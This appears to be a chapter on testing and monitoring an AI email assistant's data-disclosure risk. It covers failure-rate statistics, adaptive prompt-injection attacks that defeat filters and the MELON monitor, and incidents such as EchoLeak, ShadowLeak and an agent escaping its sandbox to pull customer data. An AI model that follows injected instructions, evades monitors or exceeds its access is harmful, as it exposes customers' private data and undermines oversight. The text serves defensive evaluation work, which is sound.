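By the rule of three, n attempts without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 attempts without a failure, and one in 20,000 takes 60,000. The original limit for accidents, one disclosure in 1.2 million outgoing actions, would take 3.6 million actions without a disclosure. At the assistant's workload, 60,000 attempts and 3.6 million outgoing actions would each take 60 years.

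If some attempts succeed, testers need the exact limit. With x successes in n attempts, it is the rate p at which x or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to x

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. Statisticians call the solution the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, and most statistics software can calculate it.

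| Successful attacks in the test | Attempts needed to show 1 in 1,000 | Attempts needed to show 1 in 20,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 210,000 |

To calculate a range with both a lower and an upper end, testers allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If three of 3,000 attempts succeed, the best estimate of the success rate is 0.1%, with a range of 0.02% to 0.29%.

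A system that meets the requirement can still fail the test by chance. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 attempts without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The company should therefore build a system with a failure rate several times lower than the limit, or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

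It can shorten the test for accidents by concentrating on risky messages. Suppose it could establish by other means that wrong-recipient errors happen only among the 600 messages a year to customers who share a name. The limit for those messages would be one in 12,000, and 36,000 test messages without an error would be enough.

### Near-copies of one attack

The rule of three requires independent attempts. In the Trajectory Labs test of Anthropic's coding agent, 720 attempts without a success would put the success rate below 0.42%. But if all ten runs of each scenario ended the same way, there were only 72 independent attempts, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

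Rewording causes the same problem. A language model can turn 60 attacks into 60,000 by rephrasing each one 1,000 times. If the filter detects the idea behind an attack, it may stop all 1,000 versions, so the test could provide little more evidence than 60 trials.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) shows how strongly successful attacks cluster. The researchers took 80 pairs from the AgentDojo benchmark, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, and attacked each pair in 24 runs. With injections tailored to each pair, 4.5% of runs against GPT-5 succeeded. If runs had been independent, attacks would have succeeded at least once on about 67% of the pairs, but they did so on only about 14%. A cautious tester would count each distinct combination of attack and task once, however many times it ran.

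### Older limits on testing

Khlaaf's objection that software does not fail at random applies to this kind of test too. NASA engineers Butler and Finelli answer part of it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accept that software is either correct or incorrect, but point out that its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its errors do too. They can therefore calculate the chance of at least one failure with the same formula as for repeated attacks.

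The strictest failure-rate requirements would take too long to verify by testing. If a flight computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

Testing takes much less time if a system receives few inputs in service and engineers can test it quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and testers could run ten a second, the same target would take 1.3 years. The email assistant is closer to this case because it receives about three injection attempts a day. If each test attempt took two minutes and the company ran 100 copies of the assistant, it could make 60,000 attempts in 20 hours, but finding 60,000 different attacks that resemble future ones would be much harder.

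*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back on two decades of work, describes the same shift. Cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the method of deciding what counts as a failure can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set a universal limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and the evidence available. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

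Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose average time to the next failure became 3.7 times longer as total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

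### What design evidence can add

Evidence about a system's design can reduce the amount of testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini treat careful design and proof as evidence that a system may be free of a certain kind of fault, but they do not accept good practice as direct evidence that the failure rate is below a particular number. In their 1993 paper, combining different kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but not strong enough to meet the most extreme requirements.

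Suppose engineers have reviewed the rule that sends each record only to the address stored in it, and they are 90% confident that it has no gap. The company then makes 3,000 attempts to get around the rule, and all of them fail. The worst case is a gap that lets through roughly one attempt in 3,000, because a much larger gap would probably have shown up in the test and a much smaller one would rarely cause a disclosure. Even in that case, using Bayes' rule to update the engineers' initial confidence with the test result gives an expected success rate of about one in 76,000 attempts.

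That is well within the limit of one in 20,000, and it takes a twentieth of the attempts that testing alone would require. But it is an average over what the engineers believe, which is a weaker claim than a 95% limit. If they were only 50% confident at the start that the control had no gaps, the worst case would be about one in 10,800, which misses the limit. The method also works only for controls that could plausibly be free of gaps, which excludes text classifiers, because nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that one misses nothing.

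### Why fixed attacks don't bound an adaptive attacker

Butler and Finelli's model requires random inputs, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one wording in a million gets past every layer. A test with 60,000 random wordings would have a 94% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who found that wording could succeed every time by reusing it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, show how large the difference can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. It chose the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defence:

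- In the gradient attack, software used the model's internal calculations to choose which pieces of text to replace. The team used this only against one defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. The team ran 32 such sessions for each sample and trained the attacking model on the results.
- In the search attack, a language model revised promising injections, and another model graded each result from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
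- In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was in place.

The table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. Spotlighting marks certain text with special symbols to help the model separate instructions from data. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters.

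| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

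With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in all 80 scenarios. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 4%. However, the search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, with a median of 58 queries per success.

Attackers can exploit the design of a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON attributes them to an injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an attacker who didn't know how MELON works succeeded in 76% of scenarios. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew and told the agent to ignore the injected commands whenever it was summarising.

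The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on fixed attacks, but the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning broke StruQ, another trained defence, in every case tested. The same method succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, both jailbreak defences. Data Sentinel flags text that distracts a model from repeating a secret key, but the attackers evaded it and made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

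As a group, people did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result of a test with one or two hired attackers may therefore depend heavily on who they are.

These success rates don't predict how often attacks on the assistant would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the search each filter's confidence score, which an outsider emailing the company would not have. They wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, rather than how much work it would take. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios.

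### Which automated attacks still work

Hofer and colleagues compared two of these approaches in June 2026 on agents without added defences. One was a gradient attack, which adjusted 30 mostly meaningless fragments of text around the attacker's instruction. The other was Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model writes several injections, a second scores the agent's responses, and the first revises the injections that scored best.

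On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of runs and the gradient attack in 24.1%. Choosing the replacement text at random worked about as well as using the gradient. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded in up to 4.7% of runs. The gradient attack requires access to a model's internal values, so Hofer and colleagues could only test GPT-5 with injections made for smaller models. These succeeded less than 1% of the time.

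Qwen3-4B often followed fake system commands, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them. GPT-5 was more likely to follow injections that looked like part of the job, such as payment instructions on a bill or a notice that it had to delete a file before it could add a calendar event. A test set full of "ignore your instructions" messages would therefore be too easy for the email assistant.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models. But *BrowseSafe++* and the agent-swarm study both found that attacks that language models revise still work on models from 2026. There is no comparable evidence here that gradient attacks work on current closed models. The company should therefore spend most of its testing budget on attacks that a strong language model revises, and add skilled human testers.

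### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A test can provide more information if it measures how close each attempt came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually doesn't. They convert each probability to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The method plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In the extreme tail, the points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect in a much larger set of queries.

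Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 queries, were less accurate, with an average error of about a factor of 20. With an error that large, a system forecast to make 0.05 disclosures a year could actually make one a year, so the method is better for finding weak designs than for approving a final one.

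The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. They therefore suit the assistant's accidents better than attacks, because customers don't revise their emails to cause mistakes. Each forecast also relies on only ten scores, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

The method needs fewer distinct test cases, but not necessarily less computing. Jones and colleagues could often read the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, but for a whole task, the company would have to estimate the probability by running each case many times. Running 1,000 cases 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and 100 runs per case are still too few to reliably detect a probability much below 1%.

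### A test procedure

The company should write down its requirement and the number of test attempts before testing starts. If it instead repeated a failed test until it got a pass, an assistant with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of passing within ten tries. If the company splits its allowance for attacks equally between ordinary attempts and one campaign a year, the limit for each of the 50 ordinary attempts on open tasks is one in 2,000. Showing that the assistant meets this limit takes 6,000 attempts without a successful attack. Showing that it meets the 2.5% limit for a campaign takes about 120 independent campaigns without a success.

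Testers should attack the whole assistant, with its real tools, access rights, filters and reviewers. Testing a filter alone can give results that are too optimistic, because the attacks it misses may also be the ones most likely to fool the agent, as in *BrowseSafe++*. The test also has to include ordinary work. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and Protect AI each cut the share of tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

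Each campaign needs a stated budget that covers the number of attempts, the attacking model, and what the attacker knows and sees. A weak attacker makes the assistant look safer than it is. When Hofer and colleagues had TAP write one injection for many tasks, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.4% with GPT-5 Mini as the attacker and 4.7% with GPT-5 as the attacker. Attacking models may also refuse to help. Before Hofer and colleagues changed the instructions, about 47% of GPT-5 Mini's final outputs were empty or refusals, which a tester could mistake for successful defences.

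Scoring errors can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. The language model that scored TAP's attacks on GPT-5 reported 3.4 times as many successes as AgentDojo's fixed checks confirmed. A scorer that wrongly reported a leak in 0.1% of harmless runs would produce about six false reports in 6,000 attempts, so a person should read every reported leak. A scorer that monitors outgoing mail but not web requests would miss every leak sent by web request. Testers can check for such gaps before the test by sending dummy records out by each route.

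The test record should give the exact version of every model, filter, rule and setting. Yang found that a service had answered some test batches with an older model than the one requested. If that happened in half of the company's 6,000 attempts, only 3,000 would have tested the intended version, and the lowest failure-rate limit they could support would double to one in 1,000.

Any change to those versions, even a fix, requires a new test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and make a system less reliable by any amount. Replaying old attacks is an easy way to check that known faults have not returned, but the company still needs new campaigns against the changed assistant. If an update raised the success rate on open tasks from one in 20,000 to one in 100, the old test report would still show a pass, but the expected number of disclosures from 50 attempts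 a year would rise from 0.0025 to 0.5, ten times the allowance.

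## Keeping to the budget in operation

Once the assistant is in use, the company has to find out whether serious disclosures become more frequent than the 0.1 a year it has accepted. For outages, Google records how much of the error budget each fault uses and pauses releases when the budget runs out. That works because a large online service fails some requests every day. At the accepted rate, the assistant would make a serious disclosure about once in ten years, so the company would have almost nothing to record.

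### Why counting disclosures is too slow

A year without a serious disclosure is weak evidence that the rate is within the tolerance of 0.1 a year. If the true rate were one a year, ten times the tolerance, 37% of years would still have none. Suppose the director who signed the tolerance had thought there was a 10% chance that the rate was one a year and a 90% chance that it was 0.1. A clean year would lower the 10% chance only to about 4%. By the rule of three, it would take 30 clean years to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.1.

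The first disclosure is a stronger signal, but it comes too late, because it uses ten years of the budget at once and pausing the assistant doesn't undo the disclosure.

The company may also miss some disclosures. If it noticed only half of them, and they occurred once a year on average, 61% of years would have none on record.

Detection often depends on how much data leaves at once. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an outside researcher's AI agent got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that makes software for developers. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, but WorkOS noticed only on 30 October, when the agent's bulk retrieval of records caused an unusual number of queries. An intruder who took a few records a day might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

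Leaks can also repeat before anyone finds the first one. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that leaked working passwords after it could not find a configuration file. The problem recurred over ten sessions, so a budget that counted only the discovery would have recorded one loss event when there may have been ten.

### Incidents that a count would have missed

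EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's mail and files. The attacker sent an email containing instructions, and Copilot followed them when it later retrieved the email to answer a user. It collected other data and put it into a web address. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, describes three controls that failed on the same email:

- Microsoft's prompt-injection filter did not recognise the email as an attack.
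- Copilot's link removal left in certain links written in a less common format.
- The user's program loaded images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on an approved domain fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf.

The data leaked as soon as Copilot returned its answer, without the user clicking anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. A count of disclosures would therefore have stayed at zero, even though one email could get past three layers. It would have been more useful to log the researchers' demonstration as a joint failure and re-estimate the joint miss rate.

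The same paper describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The request came from the agent's servers, so the customer's logs might not have recorded any of these leaks.

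A fixed rule can also stop working without any recorded loss. Microsoft's customers can forbid Copilot Chat to process emails with certain confidentiality labels. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that a code error let Copilot use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Copilot had summarised confidential emails while policies forbidding this were active. If Copilot showed those summaries only to the owners of the folders, nobody saw anything new and the number of loss events was again zero.

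### Near misses

A near miss is a harmful action that one layer let through and a later layer stopped. Near misses are much more common than disclosures, so a change in their number shows up sooner. The table assumes 50 injection attempts a year on the open tasks, each leading to one harmful message, and three layers that each miss 10% of what reaches them.

| What happens to the harmful messages | All layers work | The rules stop working |
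|---|---:|---:|
| The rules stop them | 45 | 0 |
| The judge stops them | 4.5 | 45 |
| The reviewer stops them | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| They become disclosures | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If the rules stopped working, the judge would block a harmful message about every eight days instead of every 12 weeks. Waiting for a disclosure would take two years on average.

The company expects five harmful messages to get past the rules in a year, and it could investigate whenever the count reaches 12. Chance alone would cause that in about one year in 180. If the rules' miss rate rose to 30%, the count would reach 12 in about four years out of five.

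However, a message that gets past every layer isn't recorded as a near miss. If the reviewer started approving everything, near misses at that layer would fall to zero and the record would look better. The company therefore also needs to test each layer with messages known to be harmful. It can start, without risk, by having the judge rate the 45 messages a year that the rules have already blocked.

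### Planted records

A planted record belongs to an invented customer, so nobody has a legitimate reason to send it outside the company. The company can search outgoing traffic for the invented account numbers. It can also put working email addresses in the records and watch for mail from strangers. The second method could reveal even a leak like ShadowLeak, but only if the thief used the address.

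Planted records reveal bulk theft much better than single mistakes. If 1% of customer records are planted, the disclosure of one random record has a 1% chance of exposing a planted one. A theft of 100 records has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a theft of 300 has a 95% chance. A search for account numbers will also miss a message that says only that a customer has fallen behind on payments.

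They are more useful in regular tests. An administrator could have put an invented confidential email in each mail folder and asked Copilot every morning to summarise it. That would have revealed the labelling fault on the first day, because the rule failed the same way each time.

### Scheduled attacks

The company can attack its live assistant on a schedule, trying to make it send planted records to mailboxes the company controls. Because the company knows how many attacks it sent, it can calculate the attacks' success rate. At 120 attempts a week on open tasks, it would make about 6,200 a year. That is enough to check the limit of one in 2,000 once a year, provided that the attacks are distinct and the assistant doesn't change.

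Large changes would show up much sooner. If an update raised the success rate to one in 100, the attempts would have a 70% chance of revealing it within one week and a 91% chance within two.

Some of the tests should be adaptive campaigns, because a fixed set of attacks can miss what a persistent attacker would find. Verifying the 2.5% limit takes about 120 campaigns without a successful attack, so one campaign a month is too few. But if each campaign's chance of success had risen to 30%, at least one of a year's 12 campaigns would almost certainly succeed.

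Reviewers should not know which messages are tests. If the rules and the judge work as planned, only about one test message a week will reach a reviewer, so the company should send extra test messages straight to the reviewers.

### Sampled audits

Auditors who read messages the assistant has already sent can find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to test for, but they learn little about rare mistakes from a random sample. If they read 1,000 of the year's 60,000 outgoing messages and found no disclosures, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 180 disclosures a year.

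Auditors should concentrate on the 3,000 messages a year for which the assistant can choose any recipient. There are about eight a day, so auditors can read them all. Auditors should not review messages they approved themselves.

Auditors miss mistakes too. The company can measure how often by adding 20 invented bad messages to the messages they review. If auditors find 15, they probably find about three quarters of the real ones, but the test is so small that the true share could be from about 51% to 91%.

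### Charging actions to a shared account

Monitoring finds problems, but agents can do a lot of damage before anyone responds. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes limiting that damage by making all of an organisation's agents share a single budget.

In the example, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company accepts at most $250,000 of exposure a day. A price alert gives every agent a reason to buy at once. Each order is within the $50,000 limit, so a guardrail that checks orders one at a time approves them all.

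In the proposed system, software outside the agents estimates the loss that an action would leave after any refund or cancellation, and reserves that amount in the account before the action runs. If the reservation would overdraw the account, the software refuses the action or refers it to a person. The estimate is set high enough that the real loss should exceed it only 5% of the time. In the simulation, an order loses 25% of its value on average, but the software reserves 52%, or $7,800 for a $15,000 order. Agents can't set these amounts, and for an action of unknown type the software reserves as much as it would for the most expensive type the action might be.

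The table gives the average exposure as a multiple of the company's limit.

| Number of agents | Checks on each action | Shared account |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

With 50 agents, the company exceeded its limit in all 300 simulated runs under per-action checks and in none under the shared account. The account let through all routine orders before the price alert, but only 14% of the orders in the burst that followed. Once the agents had used up the budget, even routine orders had to wait for the account to refill.

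The simulation also included a circuit breaker that halted every agent once observed losses reached the limit. Exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker detected losses instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when it detected them 50 time steps late, the full length of the burst. Pausing agents after a loss would probably work even less well for disclosures, which can stay hidden for weeks or permanently.

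### When the charges are wrong

The account limits only the charges, so real losses can exceed the limit if the charges are too low.

| Condition | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---:|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct amount | 32% |
| Agents' final transfers wrongly labelled refundable | 77% |
| Price alert also reduces what the company can recover | 59% |
| The same, with charges corrected after five time steps | 39% |

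If charges are set at half the correct amount, the account charges 26% of an order's value, barely more than the average loss of 25%, which leaves almost no margin for bad luck. If charges are four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending goes through, but operators can at least see that happening.

Correlated losses are harder to handle because the account adds up charges as if the losses were independent. When the price alert also makes orders harder to cancel, the average loss rises to 75% of an order's value while the charge stays at 52%. Correcting the charges ten time steps into the burst was no better than leaving them uncorrected.

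Shared triggers are common in agent tests. Mohammadi examined AgentDojo runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted injection, and on average 84% of them took the same external action. A single email containing a working injection could similarly cause the assistant to take the same action across many of its tasks.

### Putting a price on a disclosure

Mohammadi acknowledges that data exposure is harder to put on a common scale than money. Even official severity ratings can differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the rating in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

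For the assistant, a larger difficulty is that disclosures are so rare. Suppose a serious disclosure costs $500,000 and the yearly budget is $50,000, the expected cost of 0.1 disclosures. There are at least three ways to charge for one of the 3,000 open messages:

- The worst case is $500,000, so the account would refuse the first message of the year.
- The loss that a message exceeds only 5% of the time is $0, because far more than 95% of messages cause no loss. The account would never refuse anything.
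- The expected loss is $8.33 if one message in 60,000 causes a disclosure. The year's messages would then cost $25,000, exactly the half of the budget set aside for accidents. But if the true error rate were ten times higher, the account would still charge $8.33.

The company would do better to limit something it can count, such as the number of customers whose records go to unlisted addresses in a day. That number is normally about eight. A cap of 20 would stop a hijacked assistant from sending out thousands of records overnight, though it would not prevent the first disclosure.

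### A budget for a single task

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a shared budget of 20 points to the steps of one task. Before each step, their system generates 200 possible outcomes, scores the risk of each and averages roughly the worst 5%. If the average is less than the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. If the two are equal, the step still goes ahead, but the task ends there. If the average is more, the system rejects the step and the agent tries another. After about three failed retries, the system ends the task with a safe standard reply.

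The scores combine fixed rules with a language model's rating. Using a tool called "send_email" to write to an outside address scores at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 39 points, before the model's rating adjusts it. That is almost twice the budget, so a company whose agent answers customers' emails would probably need different scores.

On AgentDojo, the system cut successful attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.78% to 1.36% and hardly changed the share of tasks completed. Results were weaker on Agent Security Bench, where injections in outside content still succeeded in 29.73% of cases on average, down from 48.60% without a defence. This is a 39% reduction, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 70.25%. The budget seems to matter, because removing it raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 45.65% to 73.75%.

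Pan and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate of 36.68% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but this equals the share of tasks the agent did not complete. An agent with no defence, which can't raise an alarm, scores 43.26% on the same measure, so the real false-alarm rate is unknown. The system also needs 2.34 times as much computing as an undefended agent.

Even the 1.36% is about 27 times the assistant's limit of one in 2,000. Because every task starts with a full budget, an attacker who sends 50 emails gets a new budget with each one. Only a budget shared across tasks, like Mohammadi's, would account for the repeated attempts.

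### Predicting an unsafe outcome

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that tries to intervene before an agent reaches an unsafe state. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It estimates from recorded runs how often each situation leads to another, then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

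| Response in simulated household tasks | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt if it is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings preserved much more of the agent's usefulness than halting did, but left more than five times as many unsafe outcomes. In separate driving tests, the monitor raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but flagged 75% of safe cases at 50% and all of them at 70%.

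These failures were common enough to learn from 30 recorded runs per scenario, but 30 runs of the email assistant would almost certainly contain no disclosure. The household version of the monitor allows for unseen events by adding one imaginary observation of each possible outcome. After 30 correct messages, with disclosure as the only other possible outcome, it would estimate the chance of disclosure at 1 in 32, almost 1,900 times the limit of 1 in 60,000. Wang and Wei calculate that a formal guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 runs and would place the estimate only within 10 percentage points of the truth.

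Newer monitors learn from longer sequences of actions. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Their monitor intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of such gradual unsafe sequences. In a live test, the monitored agent kept about 90% of its usefulness but reached a safety rate of only 73%.

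### When to stop the assistant

Choosing the right response automatically is difficult. The monitor in *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) can allow a plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision. It chose the correct response in 64% of 128 invented cases. The company should therefore write down in advance which events will lead it to suspend the assistant. The triggers below were chosen for this example.

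| Trigger | Immediate response | Who may allow a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Someone confirms a serious disclosure or finds a planted record outside the company | Stop all sending | The director who signed the tolerance |
| A scheduled attack obtains a planted record | Stop open tasks | Head of security |
| Twelve harmful messages get past the rules in a year | Stop open tasks | Head of security |
| Logs are missing, or a model or filter has changed without a retest | Stop open tasks | Head of security |
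| Open messages reach the daily cap | Hold further open messages | Manager on duty |

Software should apply these stops automatically, and anyone on duty should be able to stop the assistant if they suspect a problem. Only the named people may restart it, and their pay or targets should not depend on how many tasks it completes.

A false stop costs far less than a disclosure. Suspending the open tasks for a week affects about 115 tasks and loses the company about $580 in savings, which is worthwhile if the suspension has more than a 0.12% chance of preventing a $500,000 disclosure. Suspending the whole assistant for a week costs about $11,500, so the chance of preventing that disclosure would have to exceed 2.3%. Both cost estimates assume that employees can still do the work by hand, so the company must keep enough trained people to take over.

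Attackers might trigger stops to disrupt the business. Limiting most stops to the open tasks reduces the disruption. Mohammadi found a similar benefit in the simulation from giving each workflow its own budget. When one workflow misbehaved, another kept 89% of its activity, compared with 48% under a single budget.

Urgent work may justify exceptions during a stop. Mohammadi would count these separately, under their own limit, so that approved risks stay visible and don't raise the ordinary budget. In the assistant's case, an employee could send the urgent message personally and record why.

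### What should permit a restart

A quiet period is not enough. At one disclosure a year, ten times the tolerance, a month would pass without one 92% of the time. The people deciding on a restart should instead ask for evidence that:

- engineers have reproduced the failure on the old version, and the same input no longer causes it on the new one
- someone has searched earlier messages for other disclosures with the same cause
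- the changed assistant has passed a full retest, including 6,000 new attempts on open tasks
- the monitoring raises an alarm when testers repeat the failure with a planted record.

After a serious disclosure, the director also has to reconsider the estimated rate. If there was a 10% chance beforehand that the true rate was one disclosure a year instead of 0.1, a disclosure in the first year raises that chance to about 42%. Fixing the cause should lower that chance, but only if the engineers have identified it correctly. If they can't find the cause, the assistant should not go back to sending messages by itself. It could still draft messages for employees to check and send, although the company would lose part of the $600,000 a year the assistant saves.
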